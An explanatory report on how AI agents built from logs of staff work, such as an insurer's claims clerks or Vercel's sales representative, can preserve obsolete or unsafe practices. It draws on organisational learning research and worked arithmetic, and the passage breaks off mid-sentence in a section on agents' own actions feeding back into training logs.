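# AI agents that copy past operators and preserve obsolete practice

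## How agents learn from records of past work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or the physical world, rather than only answering questions. Organisations often build agents for office work from records of how their own staff have done it, because the records capture much of what skilled people do that never reaches a manual. But the people in the records worked under the rules and with the tools of their time. An agent that copies them may keep working the same way after the organisation has changed its practice, and it may also pick up habits that were never acceptable.

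A hypothetical insurer builds a claims agent from three years of its clerks' work. For the first thirty months, clerks could approve a small repair claim from a photograph alone. Six months ago, after a run of frauds, the insurer began requiring an invoice from the garage as well. If claims arrived at a steady rate, five in six of the recorded approvals follow the old rule. Those approvals were correct when they were made, and nothing in the records except their dates marks them as outdated. Whether the agent asks for an invoice depends largely on how its builders used the records to shape its behaviour.

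### The basic terms

An *operator* is a person whose work an organisation records and later copies. The operator here is a clerk, but could also be a clinician, an auditor or a driver. A *log* is a case-by-case record of what operators did. It can consist of events that business software records automatically (claim 4471, approved, 10:42), screen recordings or finished case files.

*Imitation learning* means training a system to act as demonstrators acted. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains a model to predict what an operator would do. The builders divide the log into pairs of a situation s (what the operator had in front of them) and the action a that the operator then took. They then make the recorded actions as probable as possible by choosing the model's internal parameters, θ, to maximise the sum of log π_θ(a | s) over all the pairs, where π_θ(a | s) is the probability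 the model assigns to action a in situation s. The resulting model is called a *clone*. The formula contains no term for whether an action was wise, lawful or still current. If a clerk gave approval on the basis of a photograph, the training counts approval as correct and a request for an invoice as an error.

It helps to keep apart two things an agent can inherit. An *obsolete practice* is a procedure that the organisation accepted at the time of recording and that a new rule, a new tool or better evidence has since superseded. The photograph rule is one. An *unsafe practice* is a recorded habit that broke the rules or caused harm even while it was common, as when clerks late on a Friday approve claims without opening the photograph at all. The photograph rule has an end date, so a builder who knows the date can at least sort the log by it. The Friday habit has none, and it may run through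 the newest records as thickly as the oldest. (Organisations hold on to poor procedures without any help from AI, one cause being the competency trap, in which long practice makes the old method pay better than a new one would at first.)

### Four routes from the log to the agent

Behavioural cloning, like other training on recordings, stores the operators' practice in a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. The photograph rule is spread across the same numbers as everything else the model learned from the clerks, so nobody can delete it separately. Changing it takes more training by the machine-learning team or an outside vendor, with new examples and a budget. The claims manager, who knows that the rule changed, cannot retrain the model. The manager can add a written instruction ("always obtain an invoice"), but it may not override the training.

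A builder can also extract written rules. Someone watches the recordings or the operators themselves, or has a language model go through the material, and writes the procedure as instructions, a flowchart or code. A general-purpose model with no special training then follows it. A logistics company's system, described under "Retraining and other corrections", works this way. The old practice is then recorded in text or code that anyone with access can read and change, which is a great advantage over storing it in a model's weights. But this only helps if somebody knows the rule exists and notices when it is out of date. If an engineer wrote the procedure by watching a claims clerk, there may be nobody in the claims department responsible for it.

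Process mining reconstructs a process from event logs, without anyone observing the work. Each event records a case number, an activity and a time. The software sorts the events by case and time, counts how often one activity directly follows another, and draws a map of the process from the counts. Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 small claims a month, approves them all, and began requesting invoices six months ago. Over three years, "view photograph" leads straight to "approve" 30,000 times and to "request invoice" 6,000 times. If an analyst keeps only the most common path, the map will omit the invoice step, and an agent that follows the map will skip it. If the analyst limits the data to the last six months, the map will show the current process. Whether the map preserves the old practice therefore depends on two settings, the date range and the frequency threshold, which a process analyst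 can change in minutes. Correcting the map by hand is less reliable, because software that redraws it every night from the same log will restore the old path.

The last route is memory. The builders store past runs, each with its situation, its steps and perhaps its result, in a database outside the model. When a new claim arrives, a search finds the most similar stored cases and adds them to the model's input as examples to follow. The model's weights don't change. The photograph rule is spread across thousands of separate entries, and an administrator can read, date or delete any of them, but their number makes this difficult. The search also ranks cases by similarity, so unless the builders add recency to the ranking, a close match from two years ago ranks above a looser one from last week. Many such systems also save the agent's own runs, so a claim the agent approves on the basis of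 a photograph can become an example for later claims.

Real systems mix these routes, and a single agent may have an old rule in its weights, its prompt and its memory at once. Through any of these routes, a practice can outlast the person who had it. In the opinion piece *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Crimmins, a privacy manager, contrasts this with ordinary mentoring. A junior colleague becomes an independent thinker who may reinterpret what they learned, while an agent can keep a recorded way of deciding in a stable, repeatable form after its originator has left. Crimmins worries mainly about what departing employees lose, but this stability also affects the employer, who keeps the employee's method along with any flaws in it.

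### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to collect data for the first of these routes. The software, part of a program called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, which drew on reporting by Reuters. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (2026), citing internal messages seen by CNBC, reports that the software covered sites including Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia. A Meta spokesman told Platformer that agents for everyday computer tasks "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in a memo of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

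In an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta complained that models still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. By that account, Meta wanted the mechanics of office work and had no particular interest in anyone's judgement. But a recording of a clerk using a dropdown menu also shows which entry the clerk picked, so a model that learns to predict the clicks will get examples of both the mechanics and the judgement.

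Staff objected from the start, mostly over privacy and their jobs. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026), citing a BBC story, reported that by early June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition and Meta had begun to allow pauses of up to 30 minutes and requests for exemption. The company suspended the programme on 22 June because, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), anyone at Meta could read a large store of sensitive employee data. The programme was still suspended in September.

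The public record does not settle whether Meta trained a model on the recordings. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports Bosworth's later remark that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place. So somebody was processing the data, though not necessarily training a model on it. In mid-September Business Standard reported that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained models on it. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), an explainer from a small site, found in late October that the published accounts contradicted one another, and it took no position. The programme is good evidence that a large company wanted this kind of data and gathered it from its own workforce, but it is not evidence of how an agent behaves after training on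 such data.

In the same interview, Bosworth said that the scheme had gathered too much of the same thing, and that variety mattered far more than volume because repeated examples get "collapsed into one example, basically". If a builder does collapse repetitions in that way, the insurer's 30,000 approvals under the old rule would no longer outnumber the 6,000 under the new one by five to one. But the training data would still contain both procedures, with nothing to show which is in force unless the builder kept the dates.

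### Vercel's best salesperson

Press accounts suggest that Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, went further than Meta with the same approach. Canadian HR Reporter's *Training AI on top performers creates 'perverse incentive structure'* reports that the company trained an agent on its top salesperson and cut a team of ten to one human and a bot. Vercel itself describes something rather different.

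The job is sales development representative, someone who reads the enquiries that arrive through a "contact sales" form, decides which deserve a salesperson's time, and replies. In Lenny's Podcast's *What world-class GTM looks like in 2026* (2025) (GTM means "go-to-market", or marketing and sales together), Vercel's chief operating officer, Jeanne DeWitt Grosser, explained that an engineer sits with the highest performer and notes what she does. She has seven browser tabs open, with the prospect's LinkedIn page in one and the company's website in another, then queries ChatGPT and looks something up in a database. Grosser's team began with inbound enquiries because that work was the most "legible", meaning it could more or less be written down.

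SaaStr's *Vercel took a 10 person SDR team down to 1* describes how the agent was built. The engineer shadowed the representative for days and turned each thing the representative looked at into a step in a workflow, which ran as ordinary deterministic software before any AI was added. The agent then worked in parallel with the staff for six weeks, while the same representative reviewed every output and fed back corrections until she had none left to make. (Canadian HR Reporter says the shadowing lasted six weeks, apparently confusing the two stages.) The agent decided whether an enquiry was promising and what to reply, and a person still checked and sent each message. Grosser said that the share of enquiries turning into sales opportunities stayed flat, while the number of contacts each one needed fell because the agent answered at once. One person now supervises the agent, and the other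 nine moved to outbound sales.

SaaStr's account doesn't describe any training of a model's weights. Grosser did talk of still trying to "train the agent" on what reviewers reject and edit, but in a system like this that could well mean revising prompts and steps. Vercel has published a reference version, *Lead Agent*, for other firms to adapt. It calls a ready-made OpenAI model and keeps its prompts in one file and its categories of enquiry in another, both meant for users to edit. The system in daily use may differ from the template. On the available evidence, however, the representative's practice is stored in text and code, which an engineer could change in an afternoon. This is the written-rules approach, except that an engineer observed her work directly instead of using a recording.

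That gives Vercel limited protection because the reviewer was the person whose work the engineer had copied. Six weeks of her corrections could bring the agent closer to her way of working, but they were unlikely to expose weaknesses in her method that she did not see herself. Charlie Hannigan, who directs a business AI programme at the University of Southern California, told Canadian HR Reporter that a top performer may be worse than lower-ranked colleagues at some part of the job, and that a copied flaw could affect thousands of interactions before anyone detects it. He was reasoning from how such systems work and had not inspected Vercel's agent. Still, SaaStr reports that Vercel later applied the same method to 30 sales workflows, so the scale he described is realistic.

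Ultrathink's *The shower idea that killed 18 jobs*, from an AI services firm's newsletter, reports that the representatives' real criteria had almost nothing to do with the official rubric and that nobody had documented them. It is a weaker source, and it says the team shrank from twenty people to two, while Grosser says it shrank from ten to one. If the report about the criteria is right, it explains why a company would watch its staff instead of reading its own manual, and it means the agent adopted criteria that no manager had ever approved.

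The newsletter is still right that testers should compare the agent's decisions with whether the enquiry led to a sale, not with what the staff decided. A model's *agreement score* is the share of cases in which it does what the operators did. The score is tempting because it can be calculated from the log alone, but an agent that approved every small claim on a photograph would match the insurer's clerks in five cases out of six while breaking the current rule each time.

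### What the insurer would need to know

Neither company has published anything about what its system does when the practice it copied goes out of date. Before deploying the agent, the insurer's claims manager would want to know whether copying the clerks preserves the photograph rule or whether six months of newer cases correct it. If the rule persists, the agent might apply it in five claims out of six, as in the log, in nearly all claims, or only when a claim looks unusual. The manager would also want to know whether anyone could detect the rule from the agent's decisions, given that they match most of the log, and whether engineers could then remove it without damaging the rest of what the agent learned from the clerks.

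No published study appears to have trained an agent on operators' logs and then observed what it did when the practice changed. The evidence has to come from research on parts of this problem, the oldest of which concerns organisations without AI.

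## Why organisations keep inferior procedures

Organisations kept outdated procedures long before anyone could train a model on their records. Research on why they do so helps predict which practices a builder will find in a log. It also identifies what usually leads people to abandon a bad practice, which an agent that copies them may lack.

### Lessons without their history

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organisations draw on experience. Its basic unit is the *routine*, a recurring way of doing a task that outlasts the people who perform it. Routines include forms, rules, conventions and technologies, as well as beliefs that support or contradict the official procedure. Levitt and March argue that people at work mostly match a procedure to the situation and seldom calculate consequences afresh. They also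 argue that people adjust a routine when results fall short of a target and leave it alone when results are good enough.

"Organizational Learning" (Levitt and March, 1988) argues that routines record experience in a way that "makes the lessons, but not the history, accessible" to people who were not there. A new clerk at an insurer learns that a photograph is enough for a small claim. Nobody tells her that the company adopted the rule when fraud was rare and garages took three weeks to post an invoice. If those conditions change, she won't know that the rule may be out of date, because she never knew it depended on them.

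A log can also lose the fact that a decision was an exception. Levitt and March point out that organisations sometimes declare that an exception sets no precedent, which lets them bend a rule once without weakening it. Suppose the claims manager waives photographs for a week after a hailstorm and tells everyone it is a one-off. The clerks go back to requiring photographs the following Monday. The log now holds several hundred approvals with no photograph, and unless somebody removes or labels them, a model trained on it will treat them as ordinary examples of how to settle a claim.

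### The competency trap

People get better at whatever they do often. The classic evidence is from aircraft factories in the 1930s and the Second World War, where the labour needed for each airframe fell as the total number built went up. Levitt and March give the usual formula, in which the cost of the nth use is the first cost times n to the power minus a:

C_n = C_1 · n^(−a)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. With a = 0.3, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about 19%. A procedure that costs 10 units the first time costs about 2.5 after 100 uses and about 1.26 after 1,000.

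Now someone proposes a new procedure whose first use costs 6. At any equal level of practice it costs 40% less than the old one, but the staff have practised only the old one, which now costs them 1.26 per use. They need about 182 uses of the new procedure to bring its cost down to that level. Over those 182 cases the organisation spends about 93 units more than if it had kept the old procedure. Even if the old cost stays fixed at 1.26, the later savings don't repay that sum until the new procedure has handled nearly 600 cases. A manager responsible for this month's cost per claim would probably abandon the trial in the first week, and the month's figures would support the decision.

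In a *competency trap*, good results with an inferior procedure lead an organisation to use it more, so the organisation never gets enough practice with the better procedure to make it worth using. The organisation's records will then accurately show that the old procedure is cheaper.

Levitt and March say that whether an organisation falls into the trap depends on how much better the new procedure is and how fast people learn. To show how strong these effects are, each row below uses the formula to calculate how much practice a new procedure needs before it matches an old one standing at 1.26.

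| First cost of new procedure | Its learning constant a | Uses needed, about |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.3 | 704 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 182 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2,460 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 23 |

Organisations soon adopt a new procedure that is much better than the old one, so the old procedures most likely to survive are those that are only somewhat worse than the alternative. A new procedure is also more likely to be adopted if people quickly become good at using it. It is less likely to be adopted if the organisation quickly shifts its effort to whichever procedure currently gives the best results, because the organisation will then drop the new one before anyone has become good at it. In the simulations of competing firms that Levitt and March review, the firms that learned faster tended to end up specialising in the inferior technologies.

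The trap does not explain the photograph rule very well, since the insurer's management abolished it. It better explains the many small choices that no manager reviews, such as which screen a clerk checks first or which template she opens. Logs also record these choices in the most detail.

The clerks worked faster with the old procedure because they had practised it. That advantage mostly disappears when a trained agent takes over, since the agent doesn't need a thousand tries to become quick at a procedure. But the agent learns from the log of the clerks' work, which contains a thousand examples of the old procedure and few or none of the new one. It therefore copies the clerks' choice, even though their reason for it mostly no longer applies.

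### Drawing the wrong lesson from success

People in the trap judge correctly what works for them today, but Levitt and March also describe *superstitious learning*, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something although they have misread the connection between their actions and the results. This is common when results barely depend on what people do. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so the organisation commits to whichever one it started with. In a year with few frauds, the insurer would have seen low losses whether its clerks asked for a photograph, an invoice or nothing, and any of these policies would have seemed to work.

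*Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) tested something close to this in the field, using 167 acquisitions made by 29 American banks between 1986 and 1995. Zollo asked the managers responsible to rate how well each deal had gone, and compared their ratings with the buyer's share returns over the following three years, relative to similar companies. The correlation was 0.063, practically nil. Banks that rated more of their past deals as successes did worse on the next one, and the effect was stronger for banks that had done more deals. Zollo calls this a confidence trap because the banks' confidence had grown faster than their competence.

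The study is limited because it relies on one person's recollections at each bank and on share prices over three years, which reflect much besides one takeover. Zollo notes that a bank with an unusually good record would tend to do worse next time by chance alone, so he puts more weight on the interaction with experience. Still, if senior managers can't tell which of their own acquisitions succeeded, it seems unwise to assume that a clerk's settled way of handling claims has been shown to work.

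He also found that banks that had written more checklists, manuals and planning models for their acquisitions suffered less from the problem, and for those one standard deviation above the average it disappeared. He argues that writing a manual forces people to spell out why they do each thing, which exposes weak reasons. An engineer who shadows a clerk and writes down her steps produces a similar document, but the clerk and her colleagues may never discuss the reasons for those steps.

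### Where new practices come from

If practice and past success both favour the existing routine, something else has to bring in alternatives. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploitation, which is refining and carrying out what an organisation already knows how to do, from exploration, which is searching and experimenting, most of which leads nowhere. An organisation needs both, but the rewards of exploitation are more certain, come sooner and are felt closer to the people who did the work. Any process that learns from results therefore tends to replace exploration with exploitation, even when the organisation needs exploration to survive.

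March built a small simulation to show who supplies the variety. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 statements, each either true or false. The organisation also has an official view of each statement, and March calls these views the code. In every round, people who disagree with the code about a statement adopt its view with a fixed probability. The code moves towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are currently more accurate than the code. Nobody in the organisation can check directly which statements are true. March ran each version 80 times.

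Everyone eventually agrees, but what they agree on may be wrong. The final level of knowledge is highest when people are slow to accept the official view, because the code is updated only from the beliefs of people who differ from it. A mix of fast and slow learners does better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The fast learners get most of the benefit from improvements that come mostly from the slow ones.

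March then let the world change, giving each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every round. With a fixed staff, the code's accuracy rose for a while, fell to the level of guesswork and never recovered. When each person had a 10% chance per round of leaving and giving way to a newcomer, accuracy settled at a moderate level and stayed there. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. They helped because now and then one of them was right where the official view was wrong. (He adds that this depends on hiring: recruits who already think like the organisation bring little.)

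The decay without newcomers follows from the flip rate. Once everybody agrees, beliefs stop changing while the facts keep flipping, so a belief that began as correct is still correct after k rounds with probability (1 + 0.96^k)/2. An organisation that starts with every belief correct has 75% of them correct after 17 rounds and about 56% after 50, where guessing would give 50%.

This simple simulation is too pessimistic about people because nobody in it ever learns the results of their decisions. A real clerk who pays a fraudulent claim will sometimes hear about it. The fixed-staff version describes a clone better. A clone copies the existing practice at once, then learns nothing from the results unless its builders retrain it or give it another way to take them in.

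Two years later, *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) described three things that organisations overlook when they learn well in the short run: the distant future, the larger system outside their immediate neighbourhood, and failure. The paper's example of the first is Ford, which became so good at making the Model T cheaply that it had to close the plant for a considerable time to change to the Model A. Organisations overlook failure because people settle into work they are good at, fail less and less often there, and come to underestimate the risk of failure everywhere.

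Levinthal and March also noticed that learning at one level of an organisation reduces the pressure to learn at another. When front-line staff cope with a poor policy, the people who could change it hear fewer complaints. Imagine that in the last months of the photograph rule, the insurer's experienced clerks would ring the garage whenever a picture looked odd. Every call prevented a loss and made the rule look sounder than it was. If the claims software has no field for phone calls, the log shows a photograph followed by an approval, and an agent trained on it will learn the rule without the workaround that made it tolerable.

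### Habits that were never safe

The old practices discussed so far were at least acceptable once, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how a practice that was dangerous all along can come to seem normal. The joints in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets were sealed with rubber rings that hot gas was not supposed to damage, but on the second flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with similar damage, the engineers had a precedent for accepting it, and they came to expect what they would once have treated as a warning. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and seven people died.

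Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that the people involved had largely followed their organisation's procedures. They had widened their idea of what was normal in small steps that each looked reasonable, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. But a run of successes is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Before the Challenger disaster, 24 shuttle missions had returned safely. A practice with a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe on each use would get through 24 uses unharmed about 62% of the time.

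The clerks who approve claims late on a Friday without opening the photograph are a more ordinary case, and unlike Vaughan's engineers they know that they are breaking a rule. The same arithmetic applies. If one small claim in 200 is fraudulent, a clerk who approves 50 without checking them has a 78% chance of approving no fraudulent claims, and any she does approve may never be discovered. The economists Nelson and Winter (1982) wrote in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that routine operation is consistent with "laxity, slippage, rule-breaking, defiance, and even sabotage", as long as colleagues expect it and results stay within the usual range. They even thought that a few people suddenly returning to the official standard could disrupt everyone else's work.

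For someone building an agent, how often a habit appears in the log is a poor guide to its safety. A habit may be common because it works, or because the harm it causes is rare, delayed or invisible to the operators, and the log looks the same in each case.

### Experiments on people

Laboratory experiments can show, at least on a small scale, that practice itself makes people miss a better method. Case histories involve too many other factors to show this.

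The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiment in 1942. As Binz and Schulz (2021) describe the task, participants had to measure out a set amount of water using three jars of different sizes. With jars A, B and C holding 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, they could fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). After a series of problems that this formula solved, participants were given jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The formula still works, but adding A and C is much easier.

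People who had not done the practice problems saw the short solution at once, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), while those who had done them tended to keep using the long one. (*Einstellung* is German for a set or attitude, here a mind already prepared for one kind of answer.) In a harsher test, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the old formula fails and only subtracting 3 from 28 works. The only clear figures to hand come from an anonymous web page, *When Familiar Solutions Block Better Ones*, which reports second-hand that 64% of the trained participants failed this kind of problem, against 5% of the others. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but the effect is well established. *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) also found that more practice made performance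 worse.

A warning does not always break the habit. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, Futility Closet reports, but many did not. According to a later assessment, reproduced in a support document from Psychology Software Tools, attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had on the whole been quite ineffective. Some of the persistence may be sensible, however. When experimenters in another study said that one formula would solve every problem, participants kept to it partly because it was quick and convenient. The long method in a water-jar puzzle takes only a few seconds, so people have little reason to look for another.

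Even experts can miss a better method when they already know a familiar one. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous pattern and a shorter, less familiar one, and asked for the shortest. Players who had spotted the famous pattern said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. *Inflexibility of Experts*, a companion paper from the same year, estimated that a familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The best players were the least affected, so expertise seems to cause the problem but also, at a high enough level, to give some protection against it.

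This matters to anyone who asks operators to check a copy of their own work. The chess players sincerely believed they had considered the alternatives, and an interviewer would have recorded that they had.

Luchins and the chess researchers tested people one at a time, while office routines usually involve several. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, designed a card game to produce a routine between two people in the laboratory. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1994) gives the rules and reports a repeat of the experiment in which 32 pairs played 40 games each. The game uses six cards, the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black one. Each player holds one card, and four lie on the table, two of them face down. The pair must get the red two onto a target square by swapping cards, and faster pairs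 earn more. One player may swap with the card on the target only if the two cards match in colour, and the other only if they match in number, so neither can manage every deal alone.

Pairs in the original experiment settled into interlocking patterns of play. Cohen and Bacdayan argue from the players' behaviour that each person had stored their own part in procedural memory, which holds skills such as riding a bicycle and is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. They warn that such patterns can do harm when people automatically apply them to situations they don't suit. Egidi found that each player had worked out a few private rules of the form "if I see this, I do that", after exploring only a small part of what was possible, rather than memorising whole sequences. The joint routine arose from those rules without anyone planning it. In an office, that would mean no single operator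 could describe the whole procedure to an engineer.

Later experimenters used the game for a test closer to the insurer's problem. They trained two groups on different sets of deals, each favouring a different strategy, and then gave both groups the same new deals. The groups still played differently because of what they had practised, and some players in each used the strategy from their training on every deal, even where it was inefficient. One would fear the same of an agent trained mostly on old claims. But these players could have changed their strategy at any moment, and many of them did vary it.

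### Three objections

Nelson and Winter argue that routines are useful because an organisation remembers largely by doing. Much of what its people know is tacit, meaning that they can do it without being able to explain it, and they retain it only through use. A manual can't replace this, because much of the knowledge is in how one person reads another's signals. A procedure that an outsider sees as inefficient may therefore be the only place where the organisation keeps knowledge it needs. The same reasoning implies that staff who hand a task over to an agent will lose the skill, a problem discussed under "Retraining and other corrections".

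Nelson and Winter add that a routine is also a truce. People in an organisation want different things, and the usual way of working settles who does how much and who defers to whom. An improvement that looks obvious from outside can fail because somebody sees it as a breach of that settlement. Suppose the insurer's finance department countersigns every claim above a certain sum, a step that ended a quarrel ten years ago and has caught almost no errors since. The step is worth keeping while both departments still care about it. An agent that learns from the log to wait for a countersignature will keep waiting after the quarrel is forgotten, and it has no stake in the settlement. Nelson and Winter's reasons for caution about changing what people do are good ones, but they apply only partly to a machine that copies those people.

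Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland made a different objection in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003). They distinguished the general idea of a routine, such as "how we handle claims", from each performance of it. No two performances are quite alike, because people adapt to the case and improvise. Sometimes they find that an improvisation works better, and the general idea changes. On this view, routines change continually from within, and it is wrong to picture an organisation as stuck until a shock arrives.

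The correction is fair, and it sharpens the comparison with agents. A log contains performances, and a clone can reproduce some of their variety because it learns how often the clerks did each thing. But the process that Feldman and Pentland describe also needs someone to notice that a variation went well and repeat it on purpose. If nothing feeds results back into the system, variation in its output won't improve the procedure.

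The third objection concerns the evidence. Levitt and March cite the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example of something that persists despite being far from the best available. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis went back to the sources and found little evidence for this claim. The case for the rival Dvorak keyboard rested heavily on a poorly controlled wartime US Navy trial in which August Dvorak himself seems to have been involved. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that when a better standard would repay the cost of switching, somebody stands to profit by arranging the switch.

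The keyboard is best dropped as an example, but the critics' general argument, that the profit motive drives out inferior practices, does less damage to the idea of a competency trap. Levitt and March already accept that a large advantage tends to break the trap. The profit motive also works much more weakly inside an organisation than in a market. Nobody can set up a rival claims department within a company and take over the work by using a better procedure, such as asking for invoices.

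### When a model replaces the people who decide

Software makes an organisation's routines easier to retrieve and more reliable, which Levitt and March considered a mixed blessing. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules that programmers had taken from specialists, removed what they called the "fortuitous experimentation" that happens when people misremember a procedure or look up the wrong one. They expected this to make it harder for organisations to learn.

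Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, extend that idea to models trained on data. They argue that when such models take over decisions, an organisation risks having less variety in its routines and less understanding of the causes and context behind them, which worsens the myopia of learning. They add that some conditions would reduce the danger and others would increase it. Balasubramanian (2024), in a later summary, *In the News and Trending*, gives the example of a company choosing five candidates from 100 applications. A model trained on past choices does this in seconds by predicting the most likely outcome for each application, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit the pattern. A group of people would disagree about some of the applications and could learn from the disagreement.

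This argument is theoretical and includes no data from companies that made the change. Balasubramanian also says that the research did not consider recent generative AI, and acknowledges that newer tools may take in more of what people know. A general-purpose model was trained on descriptions of many other ways of handling a claim, and a manager can ask it to suggest some, which gives it a source of variety that a simple predictor lacks. It is unclear whether such a model uses that variety when its instructions and examples all favour one procedure, and some AI agents keep repeating earlier tool calls, as "Experiments on language models and agents" describes.

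The argument is stronger for a clone in the strict sense, because it lacks several sources of change identified in the older research. In March's simulation, recruits kept the organisation in touch with a changing world because they had not yet learned how things were done, whereas a clone starts with that knowledge. Nor is a clone a slow learner who holds on to a minority view for long enough to turn out right. Levitt and March list failures of memory and errors in carrying out a routine among the accidental sources of experiment. A clone makes errors too, but its weights are the same the next day, while a clerk who forgets to ask for a photograph and later hears from an angry fraud team has learned something. Levitt and March also mention managers, who are expected to change things and often have too much faith in their own ideas, whereas a clone does not start a job wanting to change how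 it is done.

The number of people doing a job also matters. An insurer with twenty clerks can compare their methods, because each judges a doubtful photograph slightly differently. If it replaces them with twenty copies of one clone, it has only one method to observe, however many claims the copies process. When Vercel moved nine of its ten representatives off inbound enquiries, it kept the best method it had but lost most of the people who might have found a better one by chance.

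## What copying does to the practices in a log

When an agent copies a log in which the practice changed partway through, much of its behavior can be predicted from how often each practice appears. The insurer's log covers 36 months, with 1,000 small claims in each. The clerks followed the old photograph rule for 30 months and the new invoice rule for six, so 30,000 of the 36,000 claims show the old practice. In medicine, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warned that models trained on health records learn existing procedures, which may differ from formal best practice, and that biases in their predictions can enter later training data.

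### The clone reproduces the proportions in the log

Behavioural cloning maximises the sum of log π_θ(a | s) over the log. Suppose that nothing in the input reveals a claim's date, so that all 36,000 claims look alike to the model. The clerks approved 30,000 of them on a photograph and requested an invoice for 6,000. If the model gives probability p to approving, the sum is

30,000 · log p + 6,000 · log(1 − p)

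The log-likelihood is largest where 30,000/p = 6,000/(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6. The best-fitting clone therefore gives the old procedure a probability of 83%, the same as its frequency in the log. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes this objective as maximum likelihood estimation, which recovers the whole distribution of the demonstrators' behaviour. A log with ten times as many claims in the same proportions would give the same 83%.

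Training on this log can also worsen a model that starts out correct. Training reduces the average penalty per claim, where the penalty is minus the natural log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. The average is 0.45 for the 83% clone and 3.84 for a model that follows the current rule by requesting an invoice with 99% probability. Training therefore makes the second model more likely to request a photograph instead.

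The software that runs the clone has to choose actions using the clone's probabilities. If it samples, drawing each action at random according to those probabilities, the agent uses the old procedure on 83% of new claims. If it always takes the most likely action, the agent uses the old procedure on every claim, and the six months of newer cases have no effect. Many language models have a temperature setting that allows something in between. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 5 to 1 become 25 to 1, and the agent uses the old procedure on 96% of claims.

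| Agent | Claims handled the old way | Agreement score on the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the likeliest action | 100% | 83% |
| Samples | 83% | 72% |
| Follows the current rule | 0% | 17% |

A builder who chose among these agents by agreement score would pick the one that never follows the current rule.

These figures assume that the clerks all switched on the same day, that training finds the best fit and that the claims look alike. If the input includes the date, a flexible model can learn to approve claims on a photograph up to month 30 and to request an invoice afterwards. It would probably still request invoices in month 37, but this isn't guaranteed because the log contains no claims from that late.

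A partial clue to the date can make the clone more likely to follow the old procedure on some claims. Suppose the insurer redesigned its claim form when it changed the rule, but only half its customers use the new form. The clone learns to request an invoice whenever it sees the new form. For the old form, the log has 30,000 approvals on a photograph and only 3,000 invoice requests, so the old procedure's share is 91%, compared with 83% across the whole log.

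### Giving recent months more weight

Builders can make recent cases count for more in training. Suppose each month's weight halves every four months of age, a half-life that researchers have measured in hospital records (see "Evidence from hospital records and systems in use"). The latest month has weight 1, and a month that is k months older has weight 2^(−k/4). The old procedure covers the months from k = 6 to k = 35, so its share of the total weight is

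(2^(−6/4) − 2^(−36/4)) / (1 − 2^(−36/4)) ≈ 0.35

An agent that samples its actions would now use the old procedure on about 35% of claims, while an agent that always takes the most likely action would never use it. With a long log, the most likely action switches to the new procedure once the new rule has been in force for about one half-life.

Weighting claims by age also makes the clone forget things that are still true. All 36 months together count for about as much as 6.3 months at full weight, and a claim from the first month counts for 1/430 of a claim from the last. If the only hailstorm in the log came in the first year, the clone learns very little from it. Weighting by age also does not correct an unsafe habit that never changed. If clerks skip the photograph on 5% of claims in every month, the clone will skip it on 5% of claims whatever the half-life.

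### When the agent's own actions enter the log

Once the agent is at work, its decisions may become training data for its successor. Suppose it starts on the day the rule changes, when the log holds 30 months of the old procedure. The staff adopt the new procedure at once. The agent handles a share s of the cases and repeats whatever the log's majority did, and its actions enter the log unmarked. After t months, the log contains 30 + st months' worth of the old procedure and (1 − s)t of the new. The new procedure becomes the majority when (1 − s)t exceeds 30 + st, which takes

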